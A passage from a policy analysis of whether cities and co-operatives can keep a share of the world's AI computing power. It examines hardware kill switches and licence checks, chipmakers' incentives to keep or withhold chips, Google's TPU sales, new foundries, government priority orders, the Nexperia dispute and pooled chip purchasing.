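| Location checks by signal delay, in software | Near-term |
| Location checks built into hardware that resists tampering | Requires R&D |
| Licence checks based on existing security features | Near-term |
| Licence checks that can withstand a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches embedded in the chip | Requires R&D |
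| Remote slowing or disabling | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
| Limits on links between chips | Speculative |

Fleet Intelligence suggests that the second rating was cautious, since Nvidia now relies on software to locate chips. Remote disabling may be harder to achieve politically than technically. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets one party turn off their chips.

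Limits on communication between chips would particularly hurt dispersed owners who wanted to pool their machines. One proposal would keep communication with chips outside an approved group below 1 gigabyte a second. An owner could still run models within its own group but would struggle to train a large model with other owners. This limit may become less effective as training methods improve. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though frontier models are much larger.

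### Do Nvidia's chips already have a kill switch?

In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about a suspected back door in the H20, the weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. It demanded documents about the alleged back door, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, but did not publish proof.

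Nvidia denied the claim within a week. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by its chief security officer, says that Nvidia's GPUs have none of these and never should, because hackers could use them too. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device with a backdoor for the government. Researchers soon found flaws in the chip, and only one commercial phone ever used it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law.

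The denial is credible, though Nvidia had an interest in making it. Proof of a hidden switch would ruin its foreign sales, and Chinese engineers have had years to examine its chips. But the denial covers only the chips and firmware that existed at the time. Nvidia signs the firmware its chips will accept, so it could later offer an update that added a restriction. In its 2025 statement, Nvidia approved of optional software that users control, and a year later it made such software compulsory for one group of customers.

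Nvidia has also restricted how buyers could use its chips. In 2021 it sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a limit that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia then released a test driver that mistakenly removed the limit. The episode shows that a chipmaker can slow one kind of work without slowing others, and that software restrictions can fail.

### Can anyone switch off the factories?

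It may already be possible to disable some chipmaking machines remotely. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML had reportedly assured Dutch officials that it could do this remotely.

Using that switch would stop the flow of new chips without affecting any accelerator already in use. It would not in itself reduce the dispersed owners' share, because the halt would affect every buyer.

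Withdrawing maintenance is a slower way to reduce a factory's output. The Match Act, another bill that lawmakers agreed to include in the defence package, would originally have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Eastland reports that the revised version would allow servicing with American permission. If Washington withheld that permission, a Chinese foundry's machines could gradually stop working, much as accelerators could without repairs.

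### Are older chips freer?

Petrie's security blocks are part of a chip's circuits, so nobody can add them to a finished chip. Dispersed owners therefore have a reason to value older chips, which will never contain the blocks, even when new ones are faster. Second-hand H100s might sell for more if Rubin's successors needed licences.

Older chips could still be restricted through firmware. Petrie and colleagues had earlier proposed an off-switch that would use security hardware already in some chips, because this would be the fastest kind to deploy. It would be easier to defeat than thousands of separate blocks, and an owner could refuse to install it. But if the manufacturer put the restriction in the same update as an urgent security repair, an owner who refused would miss the repair too.

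Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full controls and another 4 years to deploy them widely. On that estimate, work that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

The deployment period could be much shorter if the stock of compute kept growing at its recent pace. Suppose every new chip had a lock from a certain date, older chips stayed unlocked, and no chips were retired. With 2.6-fold yearly growth, locked chips would make up 62% of the world's compute after one year and 85% after two. With 1.3-fold growth, they would reach only 65% after four years.

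### Who could verify an owner's kill switch?

Under the kill-switch proposal, citizens could withhold their machines as strikers withhold their labour. Owners who keep chips in their own building can already unplug them, so a built-in switch would matter most to people whose chips are in a data centre that somebody else runs. They would need to know that their switch worked, that the operator couldn't override it and that nobody else could use it against them.

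Petrie's design could serve this purpose if citizens acted as the authoriser. The chips would stop whenever the citizens declined to renew the licences. But the manufacturer sets the public key in the chip's permanent circuits, so it could not cheaply give every citizen a different one. Selling the chip would not change the key, and the seller might keep a copy of the matching private key.

A group could share control of one key. Suppose ten cities each held part of it and any seven together could renew the licences. Any four could then stop the chips by refusing to sign. This would give the cities the power to strike, but a government that captured or pressured four of them could also shut down everyone's machines. If renewal required only five signatures, a shutdown would take six refusals, which would make it harder for either the cities or a hostile government to cause one.

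All of this assumes that the manufacturer built the switch as promised. Petrie suggests auditing the design, then taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips. If 1% of chips had been altered, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. At about $26,000 each, the destroyed chips would cost nearly $8 million. That might be acceptable for a country with a million accelerators, but a co-operative with a thousand would lose 30% of them.

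A sample that contains an altered chip only helps if the inspectors can recognise it. They would have to compare billions of transistors with a design that Nvidia keeps secret. If the hidden feature were in the approved design, every chip would match and the comparison wouldn't reveal it. Fleet Intelligence has a similar limit. Its attestation compares firmware with Nvidia's own records, so it can detect changes made by others but can't show that Nvidia's version is harmless.

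Open designs would make the controls easier to check. Ansari describes a proposal to put the controls in a separate processor beside the AI chip, using security circuits such as OpenTitan, whose designs anyone can inspect. Independent laboratories could then check samples against the published design. Because nobody can guarantee tamper-proof hardware, Ansari argues for hardware that reveals tampering, backed by inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Rival governments could inspect the chips together, since none would want another to have a secret switch.

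A simpler option is a circuit breaker on the power supply. Citizens could test it by opening it and watching the machines shut down, so they would not have to trust Nvidia. But the data centre's operator could wire around the breaker after the citizens left, so they would need guards or inspectors in the building.

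## Could a chipmaker or a government keep the chips for itself?

A chipmaker that kept its own output could accumulate more computing power than any other owner without refusing or restricting any particular customer. This is conceivable because Nvidia and TSMC both get chips for a fraction of what customers pay. But while chips are scarce, they would lose a sale for every chip they kept, and neither company makes a whole accelerator alone. Google comes closest to keeping its own chips, but it has begun selling them to rivals. A government might care less about lost sales, but taking control of a chip company doesn't guarantee its output, as the Netherlands found in 2025.

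### If AI needed only chips and power

The argument that chipmakers could end up owning AI starts from a thought experiment in which someone invents a system that learns as it runs and keeps improving as it gets more chips. The design leaks, and nobody can improve it much. AI laboratories would then have nothing that others couldn't copy, and whoever paid least for hardware could build the most AI.

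A foundry would be in a strong position to keep chips for itself, because it has the layout of every chip it makes, while a designer such as Nvidia doesn't know how to run the foundry's process. The foundry could break its customers' licences, accept the legal costs, fill its own data centres and leave everyone else to rent computing power. In informal versions of the argument, Nvidia is assumed to get an 80% discount on its own hardware and a foundry 50–75%.

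Current financial accounts support discounts of roughly that size. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8% in the quarter ending 25 October 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). TSMC's was 66.4% in the third quarter (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*). Averaged across all their products, hardware that Nvidia sells for $100 therefore costs it about $25 to produce, and wafers that TSMC sells for $100 cost it about $34. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the next quarter (Mint, *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, 2026).

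TSMC would save money only on its own part of an accelerator. Suppose half of Nvidia's $25 goes to TSMC. TSMC would spend about $4 to make that half and $12.60 to buy the memory, boards and other parts, for a total of about $17.

The table shows how many H100-equivalents a $10 billion budget would buy at a market price of $26,000 each. The last column uses an Epoch AI estimate, cited by Akimitsu, that servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a data centre. It also assumes that all server spending goes to accelerators.

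| Buyer | Cost of hardware that sells for $100 | Chips alone | Chips in complete data centres |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary customer | $100 | 385,000 | 230,000 |
| Nvidia | $25 | 1.5 million | 420,000 |
| TSMC, with its own design | $17 | 2.3 million | 460,000 |

Nvidia pays as much as anyone else for buildings, cooling and electricity, so its fourfold cost advantage on servers shrinks to less than twofold overall. Even if its servers were free, it could build only 2.5 times as much as an ordinary customer for the same money.

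### What would a chipmaker give up?

In a shortage, Nvidia loses most of its discount on its own chips. If it can sell every chip it gets, keeping one costs it the $26,000 a customer would have paid, not just the $6,600 it spent on production. The low production cost makes keeping chips cheaper only when Nvidia could make them but not sell them.

A chipmaker's control over new supply is a bigger threat to the dispersal of compute than its low costs. If the world's stock of compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a company that started with no chips and kept half of all new ones would own 31% of the stock after one year and 43% after two.

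Nvidia would need a great deal of money to keep its chips for itself. Its data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion in the October quarter. If it had kept all the data-centre hardware it sold that quarter, it would have lost nearly all its revenue and still owed about $27 billion for production. Housing and running the machines would have cost roughly another $72 billion over their lifetime. Nvidia has also promised its suppliers $390 billion for future parts and capacity, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier, and expects to pay $69 billion of it by late January.

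Keeping a tenth of its output would be much easier for Nvidia. It would have lost about $10.8 billion in sales, equal to a sixth of its net income for the quarter. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter. Nvidia could therefore build up a large holding over several years without going bankrupt. So far it has found more customers instead. Its data-centre sales to buyers other than hyperscalers nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion, while sales to hyperscalers rose 71%.

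TSMC is less able to do this. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, provided 68% of its third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Without those sales, its revenue would have been about $15 billion, only slightly more than the $13.8 billion it spent on factories and equipment that quarter.

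TSMC would also lose its customers' trust. The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026) credits TSMC with pioneering the dedicated foundry. If it used its customers' designs to compete with them, Nvidia, Apple and Google would have strong reason to pay Samsung and Intel to replace it. Replacing TSMC would take years, but in the meantime it would still depend on memory makers and ASML, any of which could retaliate.

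The thought experiment also assumes that nobody can improve the AI much. In practice models keep improving, so a chipmaker would have to develop its own or use open-weight models that trail the best ones by months. It would then need paying customers, and the obvious ones would include the companies it had stopped selling chips to.

### When does refusing rivals pay?

Economists call it foreclosure when a company controls something its rivals need and withholds it to gain power in another market. Lawyers and economists at the University of Chicago, including Aaron Director, argued that this is seldom profitable, because a monopolist can usually take its profit through the price it charges.

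Suppose a cloud company could earn $100,000 from an accelerator over its life, while Nvidia's own cloud could earn only $90,000. Nvidia would make more by selling the chip for $95,000 than by using it. Nvidia would keep the chip only if it could use it about as profitably as the best customer. Its high margin suggests that it already captures a large part of the available profit by selling chips.

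Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole explain in *A Primer on Foreclosure* (2007) that the Chicago argument can fail when a supplier makes secret deals with competing customers, because the supplier may be unable to collect the full monopoly profit. For example, suppose two cloud companies sell computing, and the price per unit is $100 minus $1 for every unit they offer in total. The chips they use cost nothing to make. Their combined revenue is highest, at $2,500, when they offer 50 units at $50 each. The chipmaker would like to supply each company with chips for 25 units and charge it $1,250.

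But once the first company has paid, the chipmaker can earn more by secretly supplying 37.5 units to the second. The price of computing then falls to $37.50, so the second company can pay up to $1,406, while the first company's 25 units bring in only $938. A company that expects this won't pay $1,250. In Rey and Tirole's model, each company ends up with about 33 units, and the chipmaker collects $2,222 in total. A chipmaker with its own cloud could collect the full $2,500 by refusing to supply anyone else.

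Rey and Tirole compare the supplier's problem to that of Coase's landowner, who can't promise to stop selling. Scarcity solves both problems. A chipmaker that can produce only 50 units has nothing extra to sell in secret, so it can supply both companies and still collect $2,500. If their model applies to AI chips, suppliers will have more reason to refuse to supply rivals after the shortage ends than they do now.

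A chipmaker can also use scarce supply to weaken its competitors. ServerNews' *Anthropic купит сотни тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Google TPU напрямую у Broadcom* relays SemiAnalysis's view that Nvidia-backed neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, have a strong incentive to avoid TPUs and AMD accelerators. SemiAnalysis expected more neoclouds to have to choose between hosting TPUs and getting an allocation of Nvidia's Rubin systems. This is an outside firm's reading of their incentives, and it doesn't show that Nvidia has punished anyone. But if it is right, dispersed owners could find it harder to use a second supplier even though one exists.

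These arguments all assume that the chipmaker wants profit. If whoever controlled Nvidia wanted power instead, and could earn only 80% as much by using the chips as by selling them, keeping all the data-centre hardware would cost about $21.5 billion a quarter, or $86 billion a year. Ordinary shareholders would probably replace the management, but a government, or a founder with enough votes, might accept the loss.

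The cost to Nvidia of keeping its chips would also depend on its customers. AI companies that feared domination by Nvidia would offer more for the chips, so refusing to sell to them would become more expensive. Cities and co-operatives couldn't raise their offers in the same way. Nvidia's interest in profit therefore protects its largest customers much better than it protects dispersed owners.

### Why does Google sell its chips?

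Google already designs its own accelerators and keeps most of them. It owns about a quarter of the world's compute, mostly in TPUs, and is the largest holder in Epoch AI's data. But Broadcom helps design the chips and TSMC manufactures them, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*, so Google has to pay both companies' margins.

Google still has a cost advantage. SemiAnalysis estimates that the total cost of owning a TPU v7 is about 44% lower than for a chip in an Nvidia GB200 server, and that the TPU's peak performance is about 10% lower. Google would therefore get about 1.6 times as much rated compute for its money. That is close to the advantage calculated above for Nvidia, which was also less than double.

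Google has nevertheless begun to sell its TPUs. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, told investors in September 2026 that the company rents out TPUs in its cloud, sells them to customers for their own data centres, and sells them through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPUs in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027.

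The customers include Google's main competitors in AI. Anthropic arranged to buy about 400,000 TPUs directly from Broadcom for sites it controls, and to rent another 600,000 through Google's cloud. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that Meta has TPUs on its own premises. OpenAI said in October that it planned to buy TPUs too, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*.

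According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a large portion of the compute that Google owns is unavailable to Google DeepMind because Google rents it to other firms or uses it elsewhere in the company.

This is good evidence for the Chicago argument, because Google could have denied its rivals these chips and chose to profit from them instead. Anthropic is a slightly weaker example than Meta or OpenAI, since Google owns part of Anthropic and gains when Anthropic does well. Google could also reverse its policy if it decided that leading in AI was worth more than the sales.

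Small owners may gain little from the policy in the meantime. SemiAnalysis says that up to three years can pass between first discussions and a signed agreement for Google's TPUs, and it blames Google's bureaucracy for the slow sales. An owner who got no new chips during a three-year wait would lose nearly all of its share of the world's compute.

### Can an AI company build its own factory?

Elon Musk wants his companies to make chips themselves. In March 2026 he announced Terafab, a joint venture between Tesla and SpaceX that would make processors, memory and masks and package the chips in one building in Texas. Musk estimated that the world produced about 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year and said this was about 2% of what his companies would eventually need, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project*. He wanted Terafab to produce 100–200 gigawatts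 of chips a year for use on Earth and about a terawatt for use in space.

Even the lowest of these targets would require a large share of the world's EUV machines, and perhaps more than exist, depending on how fast they run. Patel estimates that each gigawatt takes three and a half EUV machines, so 100 gigawatts a year would take 350. The whole industry had about 275 at the start of 2026. If each machine ran at its full rated speed, Terafab would need about 110, as many as ASML is considering building for all its customers in 2028. In *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin* (Jacobs, 2026), analyst Stacy Rasgon said a new ASML customer would probably wait a couple of years for its first machine.

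Terafab has made some progress. Intel joined in April (IBTimes Australia, *10 Game-Changing Facts About Elon Musk's Terafab AI Chip Megafactory in 2026*, 2026). In August the partners chose a site in Grimes County, Texas, for a factory that would cost $16.8 billion in its first phase and up to $119 billion in total (News.at, *Musks Mega-Fabrik*, 2026). TSMC invests $16.8 billion about every four months. In October *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (Frank, 2026) still described Terafab as a proposed facility. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) reported a target of test chips in 2027.

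Musk's companies plan to keep buying from TSMC, Samsung and Micron. If Terafab succeeds, they could build more computing capacity than other owners, using chips nobody else could buy. But they might then order less from existing suppliers, leaving more chips for everyone else.

### Governments as priority customers and shareholders

A government can get chips ahead of other buyers without owning a factory. The US Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically, lets the president require companies to accept certain national defence orders and fill them before others. The European Chips Act of 2023 gives the European Commission a similar power over some factories during a supply crisis.

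A government's priority orders can hurt small customers badly even when those orders take only part of a factory's output. Suppose hyperscalers have ordered 80 of a factory's 100 chips and dispersed owners have ordered the other 20, and a government then claims 40. Dispersed owners get 12 of the remaining 60 if the factory divides them in proportion to the orders, and none if it fills its largest contracts first.

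Something like this happened during the pandemic, when the United States used the act in 2021 to give American vaccine makers priority for scarce supplies such as filters. The Serum Institute of India complained that it couldn't get materials from American suppliers, although the US government said it had not banned exports.

Such orders could apply to Nvidia, to Micron and to TSMC's factories in Arizona, but the act does not let the president command a factory in Taiwan. There he would have to rely on export rules or pressure.

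Shares give a government less control than priority orders do. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded the company. The agreement gave the government no board seat and required it to vote with the board on most matters, so it can't use the shares to direct Intel's chips to a favoured buyer. Taiwan's government owns about 6% of TSMC and has a representative on the board, but this is also far from enough to control the company.

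A government could also seize a company, though the law may prevent it. President Truman took over most American steel mills in April 1952 to avert a strike during the Korean War. Two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authority from Congress. The mills were all in the United States, but half of a seized chip company's production might be in another country.

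### What happened when the Dutch government took control of Nexperia?

Nexperia, a Netherlands-based company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its factories in Germany and Britain make wafers, and before the dispute over control of the company, about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

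On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister took the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the aim was to keep Nexperia's chips available in an emergency and important technology in Europe. The order froze the company's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staffing for a year, under a 1952 law that no minister had used before, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). A Dutch court also suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's voting rights under independent administration.

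China stopped exports of Nexperia's finished chips on 4 October, according to Jacobs, in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*. Honda had to suspend production at factories in China and Japan. Later that month, Nexperia's Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plants, saying the plants had not paid for them, and the Chinese subsidiary declared its independence.

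Nexperia says its Chinese managers refused wafer deliveries, ignored instructions and opened unauthorised bank accounts (Evertiq, *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership*, 2026). Wingtech says the court-appointed managers are in effect expropriating its investment (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*).

In November 2025 China eased its export ban and the Dutch government suspended its order, which relieved the shortage. But the court ruling remained in force, and a year later the company was still split along national lines, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*.

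Each side had kept only part of the production process and had to replace the rest. The Dutch side planned a $300 million expansion in Malaysia and wanted to source 90% of production outside China by mid-2026. The Chinese side began looking for other wafers in late 2025, had made small batches of chips by March 2026 and reached trial production in July and August. Its head told Yicai that its three main product lines would have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of the year.

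Nexperia's products are mostly diodes and transistors, which are far easier to replace than accelerators. A government that seized TSMC's factories would still need Korean memory, Dutch spare parts and thousands of engineers willing to stay. The seizure could therefore reduce the world's chip supply without giving the government many more chips.

Lower output would not always deter a government that wanted dominance. A government might be getting 20 of every 100 new chips before a seizure. If the seizure cut output from 100 to 40 but let it keep them all, it would get twice as many as before and everyone else would get none. But it would need to secure every step of production, and the Dutch government could not secure even the packaging at Nexperia.

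## How could dispersed owners secure a lasting supply?

Dispersed owners would have to keep receiving about a fifth of new chips to hold a fifth of the world's compute, because an owner's share of existing compute moves towards its share of new supply. At late-2026 prices, this would cost well over $100 billion a year. Large joint orders, paid for in advance, could bring in chips within 6 to 18 months, while a new foundry would take three years or more. Neither would protect owners from a government that blocked their deliveries. That would require allocation rules that no single government could cancel, and current rules fall far short of this.

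### What would a fifth of new chips cost?

Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, or about $430 billion a year. A fifth of that is $86 billion, but a fifth of the world's new compute would cost dispersed owners more, because much of it comes from chips such as Google's TPUs, which small buyers can hardly get. If Nvidia supplied two-thirds of new compute and dispersed owners could buy only from Nvidia, they would need 30% of its output, or about $129 billion a year. Servers account for about 60% of the cost of owning a data centre, so the full cost of the data centres would be about $215 billion a year.

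An estimate based on total spending is similar. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and a fifth of that is $200 billion. Shared among a billion people, either figure comes to about $200 each per year. Owners could earn some of it back by renting out spare capacity, but to keep their share they would have to raise their spending as fast as everyone else. If world spending on chips rose by half and theirs stayed the same, their share of new chips would fall from 20% to 13%.

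Ordinary public budgets could cover a smaller target. One per cent of new compute would cost about $11 billion a year, or $11 million for each of a thousand cities.

The table compares the main remedies. The time for joint orders is based on CoreWeave's H100 purchases in 2022 and 2023.

| Remedy | Who has to agree | Main cost | Time to first chips | What it secures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint prepaid orders | Owners, a chip designer, sometimes an export authority | $129 billion a year for a 20% share | 6–18 months | A place in the queue until the contract ends |
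| Stockpile | Owners and a seller | Idle hardware | None beyond the original delivery | Repairs and short interruptions |
| Public stake in a supplier | A government and the company | Billions of dollars | Depends on a separate supply contract | Profits, but not chips |
| Allocation law | A legislature, often against suppliers' wishes | Lost sales for suppliers and other buyers | A year or more to pass, then months | A share for as long as the law lasts |
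| New foundry | A government or very large customers | €30 billion or more | 3–7 years | Another seller |

### Can new factories arrive in time?

Outside China, the main alternatives to TSMC are Samsung, Intel and Rapidus, a Japanese start-up. Samsung announced a leading-edge factory in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and planned to open it in 2024. It delayed the opening to 2026, partly because it lacked customers until Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with the company. In 2025, forecasters expected Samsung's total 2 nm capacity to be about 21,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Intel makes 18A chips in volume, but mainly for its own products.

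Rapidus, founded in 2022 with government support, started a pilot line in Hokkaido in April 2025. It aims to begin volume production in 2027 and has planned to reach about 25,000 wafers a month around a year later. Together with Samsung's 2 nm lines, that would make 46,000 wafers a month, or 28% of TSMC's target for 3 nm alone.

Rapidus may suit small customers because it is designing its factory for small batches and quick delivery. If it reached 25,000 wafers a month, used them all for accelerators and got as many good chips from each wafer as TSMC, it could supply about 5.5 gigawatts of AI chips a year, by Patel's figures for Rubin data centres. That is 27% of Musk's estimate of world output in 2026, or 14% if world output has doubled by the time Rapidus reaches that volume. These assumptions are generous for a company that has never made chips in volume. The accelerators would also need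 memory, which Rapidus doesn't make, from about 930,000 wafers a year.

New foundries add little to total supply while EUV machines are scarce, since any machine that ASML sends to Rapidus in Hokkaido can't go to TSMC. They still help dispersed owners, because a different company decides who gets the wafers. American export rules limit that decision, though, because they apply to advanced chips that Rapidus makes with American equipment.

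A rival to ASML is further away. In 2023 Canon launched a machine that stamps patterns onto the wafer instead of projecting them, but leading-edge foundries have not adopted it for processors. Substrate, an American start-up that wants to print with X-rays, said in 2025 that it hoped to make chips in volume by 2028. That would be unusually fast, since new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*).

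Public money has changed market shares slowly. The EU's first Chips Act, adopted in 2023, aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The share rose from 8.9% in 2021 to 10.5% in 2025, according to Alliancy's *Le Chips Act 2.0 veut relancer une ambition européenne*, and EU auditors cited a projection of 11.7% for 2030. Intel cancelled a €30 billion factory in Magdeburg although Germany had promised it €9.9 billion, according to Clubic's *Puces électroniques, commandes publiques, usines accélérées… La nouvelle stratégie industrielle de l’Europe* (2026). The same article cites an internal EU document that estimates Europe's investment needs at €120 billion by 2035, including €30 billion for an advanced foundry. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposal to replace the first act, suggests that pilot production at the foundry could begin between 2030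 and 2033.

Akimitsu is more hopeful about concentration in general, because companies and states created it and policy can therefore change it. One reason he gives for slow progress in minerals is that no firm will build capacity to compete with a dominant incumbent that can undercut its prices, and this also applies to foundries. TSMC has no need to cut prices while its lines are full, but that may have changed by the time a new factory opens in 2030.

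Dispersed owners would lose most of their share of compute while they waited for new factories. Suppose they held 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2026 and got no new chips for three years. Their share would fall to about 1% if the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, 5% if it grew 1.6-fold and 9% if it grew 1.3-fold. New factories can therefore help only owners who have another source of chips in the meantime.

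### Buying together and paying early

Dispersed owners could place one order and still take delivery separately. Nvidia would lose almost no revenue by refusing a single city, but it would notice the loss of a few hundred that ordered together. A pool that spent $129 billion a year with Nvidia would probably be a larger customer than any hyperscaler. The five hyperscalers together spent about $60 billion in the October quarter, an average annual rate of $48 billion each. Even a pool that wanted only 2% of new compute would spend $13 billion a year, or 3% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

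Paying early would be expensive for cities but not impossible. If the money could otherwise earn 5%, paying $129 billion a year in advance would cost about $6.5 billion a year. Cities with weak credit would need someone to guarantee their loans, much as Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity made it easier for CoreWeave to borrow.

Prepayment doesn't guarantee delivery. In 2020 the European Commission made advance payments to vaccine makers on behalf of EU countries. AstraZeneca's contract provided for 300 million doses by the end of June 2021, but the company delivered only about a third of them and argued that it had promised only its best efforts. A refund is little use to a buyer when every other supplier has sold out. A chip contract would therefore need to set the pool's place in the queue and how the supplier would divide its chips among customers in a shortage.

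Staggering the expiry dates of contracts would also help, because deliveries would shrink gradually if the supplier stopped renewing them. Suppose the pool held 20% of the world's compute and got 20% of new chips under five-year contracts, with a fifth of them expiring each year. If the world's compute grew 2.6-fold a year and the supplier stopped renewing, the pool would still hold about 10% of it after three years, compared with 1% after a sudden cut-off. The slower decline would give the pool time to find another supplier or go to court.

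Governments could organise such a pool. Under the European Union's 2023 act, the Commission can buy chips for several member states during a declared semiconductor crisis, if at least two of them ask. It can also finance production in exchange for a "priority right to the result". The participating countries decide how to use the chips or whether to resell them. Under the Commission's new proposal, member states would discuss joint purchases when a serious disruption threatens, before anyone declares a crisis. According to Clubic, national governments might also sign firm orders for European chips before a factory can supply them. Such orders would give a new foundry the customers that Samsung lacked in Texas.

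A pool also needs rules for its members. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users managed successfully. The lasting ones tended to have clear membership, contributions that matched what each member took, and penalties that rose with the seriousness of the offence. In a chip pool, the obvious offence would be buying chips at the group's price and reselling them to a hyperscaler. Ostrom also found that large systems worked better when organised in layers, which suggests that cities could delegate buying to a central office while keeping control of their machines.

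Buying together can attract stricter export controls. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* reported that in March 2026 the US government was considering rules that depended on the size of an order. Shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had a simplified process. Larger ones would have needed approval and a licence, and buyers of 200,000 or more would have had to invest in American data centres. Ten cities might have avoided the licence by buying 500 chips each, but would have needed one to order 5,000 together. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted terms like those for the largest buyers. It had to invest a dollar in American infrastructure for every dollar it spent at home, which in effect doubled the price of its hardware.

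### Can owners store chips or buy into a supplier?

Countries store oil in case supply is cut off, and members of the International Energy Agency must hold at least 90 days of net imports. Oil stays useful in storage, but a stockpile of chips becomes a smaller share of the world's compute as the total grows. If the total grows 2.6-fold a year, owners would have to start with 52% of it to still hold 20% after a year without deliveries. To hold 20% after two years, they would have to start with 135%, which is more than exists.

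Spare parts are more practical. If at most 9% of chips develop a fault each year, an owner of 1,000 accelerators would need no more than 270 spares to keep them all running for three years. This would preserve the owner's computing capacity, but not its share of total compute. Healthy accelerators are better used than stored, because in storage they earn no money and do no work that the owner could halt by switching them off.

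Large stockpiles could also alarm other governments. Barnett warns that states might hoard compute because they expect a ban on advanced AI and want machines that nobody monitors. A foreign inspector could not easily distinguish such a hoard from a reserve of spares.

Governments could buy shares in a supplier instead, but a shareholder has no special right to the company's products. In 2012, three of ASML's customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, agreed to buy 23% of the company for about €3.9 billion and to contribute another €1.4 billion to its research. The shares carried almost no voting rights, and ASML said the resulting technology would be available to every chipmaker. The investment helped bring EUV machines to market but did not reserve them for the investors.

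For dispersed owners, the useful part of that arrangement would be the research money combined with a supply contract. A government that pays for part of a factory can demand a fixed portion of its wafers in return, which it would not get by buying the company's existing shares. It would have to secure that commitment before construction, while the company still needs the money.

### Which buyers does the law put first?

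The American and European laws that let governments put some orders first were not written with dispersed owners in mind.

A company that receives a priority order under the US Defense Production Act must place priority orders with its own suppliers, so the obligation passes down the American part of the chain. A city couldn't issue such an order. The act covers national defence, which Congress has defined to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. It forbids the president to control the general distribution of a product in the civilian market unless he finds that the product is scarce, essential to national defence and otherwise unobtainable without serious disruption. Using the act to reserve a fifth of Nvidia's output for co-operatives would require a very broad reading of it.

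The EU's powers are narrower. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, must first declare a crisis, which it can do only if a serious shortage stops critical sectors from getting essential products supplied, repaired or maintained. As a last resort, the Commission may then order certain factories to fill a customer's order before others, at a fair price. The customer must belong to a critical sector or supply one, and must have tried to avoid the shortage. Critical sectors include health, public administration and digital infrastructure, so a hospital or a city government might qualify, but a household would not.

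A company that disobeyed a priority order would pay at most 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day. If the order took up 5% of its output and other customers offered more than 30% extra for those chips, the company could pay the fine and still earn more than by filling the order. Europe also has few factories that could fill a useful order, since it depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for AI chips. The proposed replacement keeps the priority orders. It was still before the EU's legislators in late October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Chips act 2.0* (2026).

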